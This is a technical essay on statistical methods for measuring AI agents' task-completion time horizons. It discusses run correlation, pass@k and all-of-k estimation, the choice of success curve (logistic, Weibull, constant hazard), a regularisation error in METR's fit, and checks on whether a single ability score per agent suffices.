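Eight runs with a run correlation $\rho$ of 0.5 give as much information as $8/4.5$, or about 1.8, independent runs. More runs hardly help, because the effective number can't exceed $1/\rho$, which is 2 in this case. The next table is for a task length at which the agent succeeds half the time on average, and it assumes that $p$ follows a beta distribution. Run correlation here is conditional on task length.

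| Run correlation | Effective runs out of 8 | All 8 runs agree | At least one succeeds | All 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 5% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 39% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 62% | 69% | 31% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The number of effective runs measures how much information the runs give about the average success rate on tasks of that length. In an estimate of the success rate on one particular task, all eight runs of that task count in full.

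On two sets of school and competition mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick found correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 between attempts at the same problem. These correlations do not control for problem length, so they include differences between short and long problems. The data had up to 10,000 attempts per problem, but for estimating the average score, the attempts at each problem were only about as informative as two independent ones. Bay and Yearick therefore recommend making about two attempts per problem and using the rest of the budget for more problems.

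That advice makes sense when new problems are free, but METR has to design each task and pay people to attempt it. Suppose that adding a task costs $C$ and each run costs $c$. A standard result from survey sampling gives the most efficient number of runs per task as

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, eight runs per task are the best choice when a new task costs 64 times as much as a run. At a correlation of 0.7, a new task would have to cost about 150 times as much as a run. Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would cost for the same task. Four timed human attempts therefore cost at least as much as 40 such runs, and designing and testing the task adds to that. So METR's eight runs per task are not obviously wasteful.

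### What the correlation changes, and what it doesn't

Suppose an agent makes eight runs at each of 20 two-hour tasks and passes half of the 160 runs. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval extends about 8 percentage points on either side of 50%. If runs at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 160 runs provide only as much information as about 36 independent runs, and the interval extends 16 points on either side.

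The wider interval applies to two-hour tasks in general. The variation among tasks doesn't matter when estimating how the agent would do if it attempted the same 20 tasks again, so that interval is only about 5 points on either side. The narrower interval is the relevant one for checking whether new testing software has changed an agent's results on an existing suite.

Correlation between runs also changes how much weight each task should get. At a correlation of 0.5, a task with 16 runs should get only 6% more weight than a task with eight, whereas counting every run equally would give it twice the weight. METR's fit gives both tasks the same weight, which is nearly right. Equal weighting is less suitable for a task with a single run, which should get a little over half the weight of a task with eight. The beta-binomial model makes these adjustments automatically.

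Correlation between runs of the same task need not change the average success curve. In the example with 20 tasks, 50% is the best estimate of the success rate either way. The same holds for a whole curve if it has the right shape and the number of runs per task isn't related to how well the agent does. If testers stopped early on tasks the agent seemed unable to do, for example, pooling all the runs would give those tasks too little weight and overstate the agent's success rate.

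Nguyen and Fithian's results also suggest that the correlation between runs has little effect on the curve. Their Model 1 treats runs as independent, yet it beat the baseline on every measure, as did Model 2.

### Succeeding at least once, or every time

A user who can make several attempts may care about the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. This is any-of-$k$ success, usually written pass@k. Someone who needs the agent to be dependable may care about the chance that all $k$ runs succeed. This is all-of-$k$ success, written pass^k. For a random task of a given length, they are

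$$\text{any-of-}k = E\bigl[1-(1-p)^k\bigr], \qquad \text{all-of-}k = E\bigl[p^k\bigr].$$

Correlation lowers any-of-$k$ success and raises all-of-$k$ success, as the last two columns of the table show. The average success rate alone is not enough to calculate either.

Any-of-$k$ success is useful only if someone can tell which run succeeded. In the five sessions described earlier, at least one of 256 answers was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%. Identifying a successful run is easy for a software task with good automatic tests but hard for a research report. All-of-$k$ success applies to repeated runs of one task. If a user gives the agent eight different tasks, each drawn at random, Agent B is no more likely than Agent A to complete them all.

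In *CWE-bench*, agents with similar success rates differ in how much they gain from retries. The run correlations in the last column below come from fitting a beta-binomial distribution to the counts. They are for a task drawn from the whole benchmark, because the benchmark has no human times.

| Agent | Success per attempt | Passed all 4 | Mixed | Failed all 4 | Any of 4 | Run correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
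| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 132 | 66 | 52 | 79.2% | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 138 | 44 | 68 | 72.8% | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 92 | 92 | 66 | 73.6% | 0.59 |

Opus has a higher success rate per attempt than Astra, but Astra passes more tasks on all four attempts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate on a single attempt is 6.6 points lower than Astra's, but it overtakes Astra if four attempts are allowed. The correlations range from 0.59 to 0.79, which is a reason to doubt that one value fits every agent.

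Zhao's results provide another estimate of the run correlation on METR's tasks. If runs were independent given task length, an agent would need a 71% success rate per run to pass two runs out of two half the time. At a slope of 0.6, tasks would have to be 1.5 doublings shorter than those it passes half the time in a single run. Zhao's median difference for leading agents was only 0.52 doublings. For the difference to be that small, the run correlation given task length has to be about 0.7, the same as the estimate from GPT-5's unanimous runs.

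### Estimating these rates from a few runs

Estimating all-of-$k$ success by raising each task's observed success rate to the power $k$ gives too high a figure, because it treats chance variation in a few runs as real differences between tasks. For example, suppose Agent A has two runs per task. On average it fails both runs on a quarter of the tasks, passes one on half, and passes both on a quarter. Its true all-of-2 rate is 25%, but averaging the squares of the observed rates gives $0.5\times0.25+0.25\times1 = 37.5\%$. The same method underestimates any-of-2 success, giving 62.5% instead of 75%.

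If there are at least $k$ runs per task, an analyst can avoid the bias by counting subsets. With $y$ successes in $n$ runs, the estimates for one task are

$$\text{all-of-}k: \;\binom{y}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{any-of-}k: \;1-\binom{n-y}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

and the analyst averages them over tasks. For Agent A, this correctly counts the quarter of tasks on which both runs passed.

For $k$ larger than the number of runs, the analyst has to assume something about how $p$ varies. If it follows a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, all-of-$k$ success is

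$$\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\alpha+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}.$$

Each factor is the chance of another success after $i$ successes in a row. Replacing $\alpha$ with $\beta$ in the numerator gives the chance that every run fails, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of any-of-$k$ success.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested this approach on mathematics and science questions with 80 recorded attempts each. They fitted a mixture of up to four beta distributions to a few of the attempts and compared its predictions with the results of all 80. With ten attempts per question, the beta fit missed the rate at which all of 60 attempts succeed by 4.9 percentage points on average, while raising the observed rates to the 60th power missed it by 12. A single beta distribution was enough in 95% of the fits. When there were at least $k$ attempts, counting subsets was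 more accurate than the beta fit. With METR's eight runs, an analyst therefore needs the beta distribution only for $k$ above eight.

Tironi and colleagues also calculated 95% intervals. For 20 AI systems on a 30-question competition, with five attempts per question, all 60 intervals contained the value from the full 80 attempts. This test is weaker than it looks because the full results come from the same 30 questions, while the intervals are 25 to 30 points wide to allow for a different choice of questions.

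Long extrapolations also depend on the tasks that the agent almost never solves, whose success probabilities are hard to estimate from a few runs. Eight failures in a row are compatible with a success probability of zero or of 30%, but the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 0% in the first case and 99.9% in the second. A beta distribution assigns no probability mass to exactly zero, so a model that uses one predicts that the agent will eventually solve every task, which is wrong if the suite contains impossible tasks.

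Two earlier studies adapt the beta distribution to benchmarks where every problem is hard. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) caps the success probability below 1, because the highest success rates in its data were between 0.01 and 0.1. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of distribution to predict any-of-$k$ success for large $k$. Such a cap would not suit METR's suite, where strong agents pass many tasks every time.

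### Judging the common treatments

Pooling all runs as if they were independent usually gives a sound average curve but intervals that are too narrow. With eight runs per task and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, after accounting for task length, the intervals are too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{4.5}$, or about 2.1. With a correlation of 0.7, the factor is 2.4.

METR's hierarchical bootstrap resamples task families and tasks as well as runs. When a resample omits a task, it omits all of that task's runs, so eight runs with the same result aren't treated as eight independent pieces of evidence. The method doesn't need an estimate of the correlation between runs or a beta distribution.

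The bootstrap counts some noise twice. A task's observed success rate already includes luck in its eight runs, and resampling the runs adds more. At a run correlation of 0.5, this makes the standard error about 5% too large. Resampling tasks within families has a similar effect. Both errors make the intervals wider than they should be, but the effect is small for intervals whose upper limit is often four times the lower one. For a horizon based on average success, METR's combination of success rates and a bootstrap works well. It doesn't give any-of-$k$ or all-of-$k$ rates, but an analyst can calculate them from the same table.

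Liu and colleagues reduced the runs of each agent at each METR task to a single result, a pass if at least half of the runs succeeded. Little changes for unanimous sets, which are the large majority. For the rest, the rule exaggerates how consistent the agent is:

| Success probability on the task | Chance that eight runs count as a pass |
|---|---|
| 30% | 19% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 70% | 94% |
| 80% | 99% |

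Because a tie counts as a pass, an agent with a 44% real chance of success is recorded as passing half the time. With a slope of 1 within a task, this lengthens the 50% horizon by about 18%. The distortion is worse at higher success levels. An 80% chance of a recorded pass on a task corresponds to a real success probability of only 58%, so 80% horizons from these data would be too long. The rule also removes the information needed to estimate the correlation between runs. Liu and colleagues chose it because their two-parameter model takes one pass or fail per agent and task, but a binomial version could have used the counts directly.

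Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fitted a Rasch model that treats the number of successes in four attempts at a task as binomial. The model distinguishes two passes from four, and its task difficulties account for the part of the correlation between repeated runs that all agents share.

However, the binomial distribution assumes that attempts are independent once the difficulty is known. If an agent suits some tasks better than others for reasons besides difficulty, the fit overstates how much information four attempts provide. Bootstrap intervals can correct for this, but only if the bootstrap resamples whole tasks rather than single attempts. The Rasch model also implies that two agents of nearly equal ability should have about the same number of mixed results, but Opus had 66 and Astra had 44. Replacing the binomial with a beta-binomial whose correlation varies by agent would allow for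 this difference and would add one parameter per agent.

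## Choosing the shape and slope of the success curve

METR's success curve is a straight line in log-odds, so an agent's results on one-minute tasks affect where the line crosses 50%, even if it crosses at tasks that take several hours. For a strong agent, a few failures on very easy tasks can change the 50% horizon by hours.

### Why failures on easy tasks matter

METR chooses the curve that makes the recorded results most likely, which means minimising the log score. A failure adds 0.69 to the score if the curve gave the agent a 50% chance at the task, and 6.9, ten times as much, if it gave a 99.9% chance. Such large penalties push the fit towards a flatter curve, which predicts fewer near-certain successes. The flatter curve must still match the agent's results on tasks of a few hours, so it falls more slowly beyond them and reaches 50% at a longer task length.

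In the March 2026 note for METR, Barry tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by changing every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours. These horizons imply that the slope rose from 0.41 to about 0.66 per doubling, which gives the following success rates:

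| Human time | Curve from the real results | Curve without the short failures |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 96% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 89% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 37% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The two curves cross between five and six hours. Few tasks are long enough to show which curve is right beyond that point, and none is longer than 30 hours. Barry found a substantial drop in the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, whose horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

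Results on long tasks can distort the 80% horizon in the same way. In the January note for METR, Kwa warned that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when it gets better at tasks it usually fails. Suppose a suite has only one-hour and 16-hour tasks, and an agent passes 77% of the one-hour tasks and 23% of the 16-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is 48 minutes. If it improves to 40% on the 16-hour tasks and still passes 77% of the one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon doubles to eight hours, but its 80% horizon falls to 44 minutes.

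The success curve fitted to Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't match its results near the horizon. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the model succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The suite had only six tasks of two to four hours, and the model failed every run at them, which pulled the whole curve down.

### The regularisation error

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program also had a penalty on steep slopes. It maximised

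$$C\cdot\text{log-likelihood} - b_j^2,$$

with $C$ set to 10. Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation and use it to keep noisy estimates from becoming extreme. But this one pulled every slope towards zero, which would mean that task length has no effect on success, and there was no good reason to expect that.

The penalty made every curve too flat. As with noisy human times, a flatter curve lengthens a strong agent's 50% horizon, but it shortens a weak agent's. If an agent succeeds only 20% of the time at one-hour tasks, lowering its slope from 1 to 0.8 shortens its 50% horizon from 23 to 18 minutes. The 80% horizons were generally too short for both kinds of agent.

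Correcting the error lowered recent agents' 50% horizons by up to 20%. For earlier agents, the correction changed the 80% horizons more than the 50% horizons. METR left the penalty in its code but made it negligible by raising $C$ to 100,000. Horizons published before the correction, such as the 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, come from the flatter curves.

### Barry's comparison of curves

The error led Barry to check how much other reasonable choices would change the horizons. Several of the alternatives limit the effect of surprising failures:

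- **Reliability ceiling.** Barry multiplied the logistic curve by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has a 0.5% chance of failure. Research on people's error rates at trivial tasks suggested the figure.
- **Cauchy curve.** This curve approaches 100% much more slowly than a logistic one. If a task is five times as many doublings below the 50% horizon as the 80% horizon is, a logistic curve predicts 99.9% success and a Cauchy curve predicts 95%.
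- **Least squares.** Barry fitted logistic and Cauchy curves by minimising squared errors, so that no failure can add a penalty greater than 1.
- **Non-parametric fits.** These don't assume a formula for the whole curve. A rolling average, for example, uses only tasks within a factor of two of the length in question, so failures at four minutes cannot affect the estimate at 12 hours.

Barry also tried the Weibull curve, which comes from survival analysis, and a curve with one slope for all agents. Some of the results for Opus 4.6 are below. They are not corrected for noise in the human times. Those below the top row are approximate because they were worked back from Barry's corrected figures.

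| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11 h 15 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min |

The ceiling is too high to make much difference. Even the steeper curve from Barry's test predicts success rates below the 99.5% ceiling for tasks longer than about two minutes, so the ceiling limits the penalties only for the shortest tasks. A lower ceiling would have more effect, and Barry did not consider the exact value carefully.

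Across the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most alternatives shortened recent agents' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and many lengthened their 80% horizons, by up to 100%. Other agents' horizons generally changed less than those of Opus 4.6. The estimates stayed within METR's wide 95% intervals.

To compare the curves, Barry removed one agent's results on one task family, refitted each curve, and predicted the missing results. Barry repeated this for every agent and family and scored the predictions by squared error and log score. The shared slope did best on both. The Weibull curve, most of the logistic variants and LOESS, a non-parametric method that fits short overlapping lines, scored nearly as well.

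With a shared slope, however, other agents' results on the missing family still influenced the fit. This probably gave the shared slope only a small advantage, because those results could affect the predictions only through one common number. When Nguyen and Fithian removed each test family for all agents at once, the shared slope still did better on every measure except the score for horizons near 50% when every task had equal weight.

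These tests provide little evidence about which curve is right at 12 hours, because most of the predictions are for much shorter tasks. Two curves with nearly the same average error can give 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differ by several hours.

In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gulyas (2026) argues instead for isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps that can only go down as tasks get longer. For 18 agents, it had a Brier score of 0.112 on held-out data, against 0.121 for the logistic curve, and a log score of 0.368 against 0.376. Barry also tried isotonic regression but did not list it among the methods that came close to the shared slope. The way the data were split could explain the difference, because a flexible curve can benefit from fitting a task family's peculiarities if tasks from that family are in both the training and the test data.

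A horizon read off a step function can also jump when a few results change. Gulyas therefore draws many samples of the data, fits a step function to each, and uses the median of the resulting curves. This gives Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of about 90 minutes, roughly twice METR's original figure of 42 minutes.

Kwa said METR had not switched to a more flexible curve because it wanted a method that was easy to understand and the suite had too few tasks to estimate many more parameters. Speed also mattered, because METR fits about 300,000 curves to produce its results, mostly for the bootstrap. Kwa added that the 80% horizon had been "kind of an afterthought" in the original study.

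The choice of curve has much less effect on the trend over time. In the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, a METR researcher replaced the logistic curve with a straight line between success rate and log human time, and horizons still grew exponentially. The researcher explained that the suite's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and agents' raw scores rise roughly in a straight line.

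### A shared slope and parallel trends

Sharing one slope across agents also removes the odd result in Barry's test, where turning a failure into a success can shorten an agent's 50% horizon if each agent has its own slope. With a shared slope, the extra success moves the agent's curve towards longer tasks and barely changes the slope.

The disadvantage is that a shared slope fixes the ratio between an agent's horizons, which depends only on the slope. At a slope of 0.58, roughly the value implied by the horizons in the table above, the 50% horizon is always 5.2 times as long as the 80% horizon. If the 50% horizon doubles every four months, so does the 80% horizon. Plotting both on a chart therefore adds no information, and their similar growth is no evidence that the length of task agents can complete with 80% reliability is growing as fast as the length they can complete with 50% reliability.

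The slope also determines how much a given improvement lengthens the horizon. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of AI automation based on workers' evaluations, illustrates this with a diagram. If the log-odds of success rise by $\delta$ at every task length and the slope is $b$, every horizon grows by $\delta/b$ doublings. For example, raising the success rate from 50% to 60% increases the log-odds by 0.41, which lengthens the horizon by a factor of 1.6 if the slope is 0.6 and by a factor of 4 if it is 0.2.

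Separate slopes allow a real comparison of the trends. Kwa and colleagues originally estimated doubling times of 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 days for the 80% horizon, with an uncertainty of about 40 days. On its page of estimates, METR cites this similarity as a reason to expect a similar trend at higher success levels. That is a reasonable guess, but no direct measurement supports it. Kwa estimated that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths.

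Gulyas found that the 50% and 80% horizons both doubled every 121 days with METR's curve. With isotonic regression, the 50% horizon doubled every 130 days and the 80% horizon every 111 days. If those rates had held from March 2023 to December 2025, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon would have shrunk by a factor of about 2.5.

The estimates for single agents vary much more than that:

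| Agent | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49 seconds | 3.1 minutes | 3.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 2.4 minutes | 45 minutes | 19 |
| o1-preview | 3.0 minutes | 47 minutes | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 1.1 hours | 1.8 hours | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.7 hours | 6.2 hours | 3.6 |

Some of this is noise, but the two largest ratios belong to agents whose 50% and 80% horizons lie on either side of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. Difficulty hardly rises there, so a small drop in the required success rate moves an agent's horizon from one end to the other. Nguyen and Fithian's Model 1 allows for this by combining a shared slope with a spline. Under this model, an agent's two horizons are always the same distance apart in difficulty, but the ratio between them in minutes can change. Model 1 is therefore a better choice than the straight line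 for an analyst who wants a shared slope without forcing the two trends to be parallel.

### Ord's constant hazard

Survival analysis offers another way to choose a curve. It starts from the hazard, which is the rate of failure among those that have not failed yet. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard for each minute of human time. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the probability of success at a task of length $t$ is then

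$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

The 50% horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that passes half of one-day tasks passes a quarter of two-day tasks. One possible reason is that a long task is a chain of steps, and an agent has to get every step right. If the agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of finishing falls exponentially with the number of steps.

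This curve has one parameter per agent, so an agent's 50% horizon determines all its other horizons. The 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 = 0.32$ times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the original study, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 50% horizon. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise. He also judged, without a formal test, that the exponential curve fitted the agents about as well as METR's curve did.

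A constant hazard fit the results for people less well. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of 6% on 12-hour tasks, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The pattern could also come from mixing people of different ability.

In the web version, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord adds that halving an agent's constant hazard doubles all its horizons, so the 50% and 80% trends stay parallel. Ord applies this rule to any survival curve, but it holds only for a constant hazard. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, halving it throughout more than doubles the horizons.

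### The Weibull curve and Ord's revision

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible survival curve, the Weibull, to METR's data:

$$p(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}.$$

The scale $s$ stretches the curve, and the shape $k$ determines how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant when $k=1$, rises as the task goes on when $k>1$, and falls when $k<1$. At $k=0.6$, the hazard falls by about a quarter each time $t$ doubles.

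Hamilton found a shape below 1 for every agent, which convinced Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Ord noted that most agents' shapes were close to 0.6 and had changed little as agents improved, while people had a shape of about 0.37. Nearly all the progress had come from increases in the scale, as parallel trends would require. At a shape of 0.6, doubling the scale doubles every horizon and divides the hazard by about 1.5 at every stage of a task.

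For an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours, the three curves compare as follows:

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 30 minutes | 92% | 82% | 86% |
| Success at 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 80% horizon | 77 minutes | 36 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 71 seconds |

The Weibull and logistic curves are close where most of the informative results lie. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted slightly better, and Barry found little difference between them on held-out tasks. But their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 6 in this example, and Ord gives a factor of 20 for METR's agents. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before seeing the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

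### A falling hazard without more reliable agents

A shape below 1 may mean that an agent becomes more reliable as it works through a task, perhaps because it has understood the problem. But differences among tasks can produce the same curve, as Ord pointed out in a footnote in 2025.

Suppose that half of the tasks of every length have a constant hazard of 0.2 per hour and the other half a constant hazard of 2.0 per hour. Most runs at the second kind fail early, so the runs still going are increasingly those at the first kind:

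| Hours of human time | Runs that have not failed | Share of those at low-hazard tasks | Average hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 71% | 0.72 |
| 1 | 48% | 86% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 34% | 97% | 0.25 |

The average hazard falls by more than three quarters over two hours, even though each task's hazard stays constant. A Weibull curve drawn through the success rates at 30 minutes and two hours would have a shape parameter of 0.62, almost the same as the typical value for METR's agents.

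Zhao proves that any logistic success curve with a slope of at most 0.69 per doubling can come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards. That includes every logistic curve whose 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon or less. The same curve could also come from tasks whose hazards all rise, if the tasks differ enough. For a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, the shape within each task could be 0.6 or anything higher.

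A success curve with a slope above a certain limit rules out a constant hazard. On METR's original suite, Zhao's estimates of the slope were slightly above that limit for o3 and GPT-5, at 0.74 and 0.77 per doubling. On the 1.1 suite, the estimate was above the limit for only one of 20 agents.

### What repeated runs can show

An agent becomes more reliable within a task if its hazard falls as it works on that task. Success rates by task length cannot show whether this happens, but repeated runs of the same task can help. If every task has a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task carry as much risk as one run of a two-hour task. In the example with two kinds of task, the agent passes both runs of a random one-hour task 34% of the time, the same as its success rate at two hours.

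Now suppose that all tasks of the same length are alike and that the hazard really falls within each one, following a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.62. The agent would still pass about half of its runs on one-hour tasks and 34% on two-hour tasks. But two runs on a one-hour task would be independent, so the agent would pass both only about 25% of the time.

Zhao turns this comparison into a general formula. Let each task have its own multiplier $Z$ on the hazard, so that the success probability is $e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$. The probability of passing two runs is the square of this:

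$$e^{-2Z(t/s)^k} = e^{-Z\left(2^{1/k}t/s\right)^k}.$$

Passing two runs of a task is therefore as hard as passing one run of a task that is $1/k$ doublings longer. This holds for every $Z$, and also on average if the spread of $Z$ is the same at all task lengths. An agent's horizon for passing two runs is then exactly half its ordinary horizon if the hazard is constant, less than half if the hazard falls, and more than half if it rises.

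The median difference for leading agents on the 1.1 suite was 0.52 doublings, which corresponds to a shape of about 1.9 and a rising hazard. For nine of the ten agents, the 95% interval was entirely below one doubling. Zhao found no interval entirely above one doubling in any of the main analyses, so the repeated runs provide no evidence of a falling hazard.

The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten intervals was entirely below one doubling. Runs launched together may fail for a shared reason, such as a server problem, which would make the difference too small. Zhao therefore also compared runs from different batches. On the 1.1 suite, this was possible for only five leading agents, and three of their intervals were below one doubling.

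### Are long tasks harder from the start?

A shape above 1 may mean that agents get worse as they work, or that longer tasks are harder from the start. For example, an agent may have to read a larger codebase before it can begin an eight-hour task than before a one-hour task. Success would then fall faster with task length even if the hazard within each task were constant. Zhao proves that final results usually cannot show whether the hazard rises within tasks or longer tasks are harder from the start, however many runs there are.

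Zhao tested the possibility with chains of simple calculations. The AI system received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and had to calculate each value from the one before. The 24-step chains were the first halves of the 48-step chains. Qwen3-8B, a small open AI system, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed.

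Further experiments suggested that most of the difference came from the longer lists in the instructions, although these added only 144 tokens. A second system, gpt-oss-20b, showed an even larger drop on longer chains, and the longer lists accounted for about half of that drop.

Recording progress at fixed checkpoints can show how the hazard changes within a run. If the hazard is constant, the chance of getting 48 steps right on a given chain is the square of the chance of getting 24 right. On the longer chains, Qwen3-8B's success rate was about 50 percentage points below this prediction, so for at least some chains the hazard was higher in the second half. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task with the correct starting value, its error rate fell back to its level on short chains.

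In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy per step fell as the number of steps increased, even when they gave AI systems the plan and the necessary knowledge. This was partly because the systems made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger systems had the same problem, but reasoning before answering reduced it. Seeing earlier mistakes cannot make the first one more likely, so this effect changes the success curve only for tasks where an agent can still recover from an error.

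Neither experiment used tasks like METR's, where an agent can often test its work and fix it. To find out whether agents become more or less reliable during such tasks, METR would have to record at fixed points whether each run was still on course, and build short and long versions of the same task that start identically.

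## Checking whether one ability score per agent is enough

The statistical models so far give each agent a single ability score. They rest on two assumptions that an analyst can check with the same table of runs. Unidimensionality means that one scale is enough to order all agents and all tasks. Local independence means that, once an agent's ability and the tasks' difficulties are known, its result on one task gives no further information about its result on another.

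Families of similar tasks, such as METR's crosswords, violate local independence. Runs at a single task are correlated in the same way. Leaving an ability out of the model also violates local independence. For example, if agents differ in how well they handle images, an agent's surprising failure at one visual task makes a failure at another more likely.

### Two agents with the same score

Suppose that in half of a suite's two-hour tasks the agent must make a program faster, and in the other half it must find the cause of a fault. Agent C passes 80% of the optimisation tasks and 40% of the fault-finding tasks, and Agent D does the reverse. Both pass 60% overall, so a Rasch model gives them the same ability. The next table shows the effect of changing the mix of tasks. The horizons assume a slope of 0.6 per doubling.

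| Share of optimisation tasks | Agent C's success | Agent D's success | Agent C's 50% horizon | Agent D's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 70% | 2.0 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 3.2 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 75% | 70% | 50% | 5.3 hours | 2.0 hours |

Neither agent has changed, but whoever chooses the tasks decides which one looks more than twice as good as the other.

In *Embodied Skill Bench* (2026), which tests agents on 100 physical tasks, three agents had similar overall success rates, from 62 to 64%, but may have had different strengths. GPT-5.6 Sol led on one group of tasks, Claude Opus 5 led on another, and Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 tied on a third. But each group has only 24 to 28 tasks, so a success rate within one group has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and small leads could be luck.

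### Correlating the residuals

An agent's residual on a task is its observed success rate minus the rate the fitted model predicts. In the example with equal shares, a one-score fit predicts 60% for both agents at every task. Agent C's residuals are +20 points on optimisation tasks and −20 points on fault-finding tasks, and Agent D's are the opposite.

Correlating two agents' residuals across all the tasks gives −1 for Agents C and D. Correlating two tasks' residuals across all the agents gives +1 for tasks of the same kind and −1 for tasks of different kinds. If one score were enough, both sorts of correlation would be close to zero. In a table of correlations with similar tasks or agents next to each other, a missing ability shows up as blocks of high values.

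Test designers call the correlation between two questions' residuals Yen's Q3, and they often examine any pair with a value beyond 0.2 in either direction. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) found two such pairs in a survey of students, at 0.24 and −0.23. Fixed question sets for language models also have fairly few such pairs. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), only about 1% of the question pairs were above 0.2 in HellaSwag, a test where models choose the most likely continuation of a text.

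That threshold is too low for METR's data. With 26 agents, the correlation between two unrelated tasks has a standard error of about 0.2, so nearly a third of unrelated pairs would have correlations above 0.2 or below -0.2 by chance. An analyst should therefore average the correlations within each task family and compare these averages with those between families. Correlations between agents are more precise because they are calculated from 228 tasks.

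### Residuals on METR's tasks

Kwa and colleagues compared agents in this way on the original suite. Across tasks, the raw success rates of two agents correlated at 0.71 on average. To remove the effects of ability and task length, they divided each residual from METR's fit by the predicted success rate. The average correlation fell to 0.38, and they concluded that some other shared factor also affects the agents' success.

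This is not evidence against a single scale. METR's fit bases each task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, so a task that is unusually easy for its length gives many agents a positive residual. A Rasch model would instead lower that task's estimated difficulty. Dividing by the predicted success rate also makes the 0.38 correlation hard to interpret. An agent that passes 10% of its runs where the fit predicts 1% gets a value of 9, while an agent that passes every run where the fit predicts 50% gets a value of 1. A few unexpected passes on long tasks could therefore largely determine the correlation.

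One shared influence may be what METR calls messiness. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features, such as a changing environment or mistakes that the agent can't undo. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But for tasks shorter than an hour, success rates on both the messier and the tidier half rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. So messiness looks more like extra difficulty for every agent than a test of a separate ability, although averages over time could hide differences between individual agents.

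In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (2025), Cozmin Ududec of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined the correlations among the residuals from METR's fit. Some groups of agents had similar residuals, and so did some groups of tasks.

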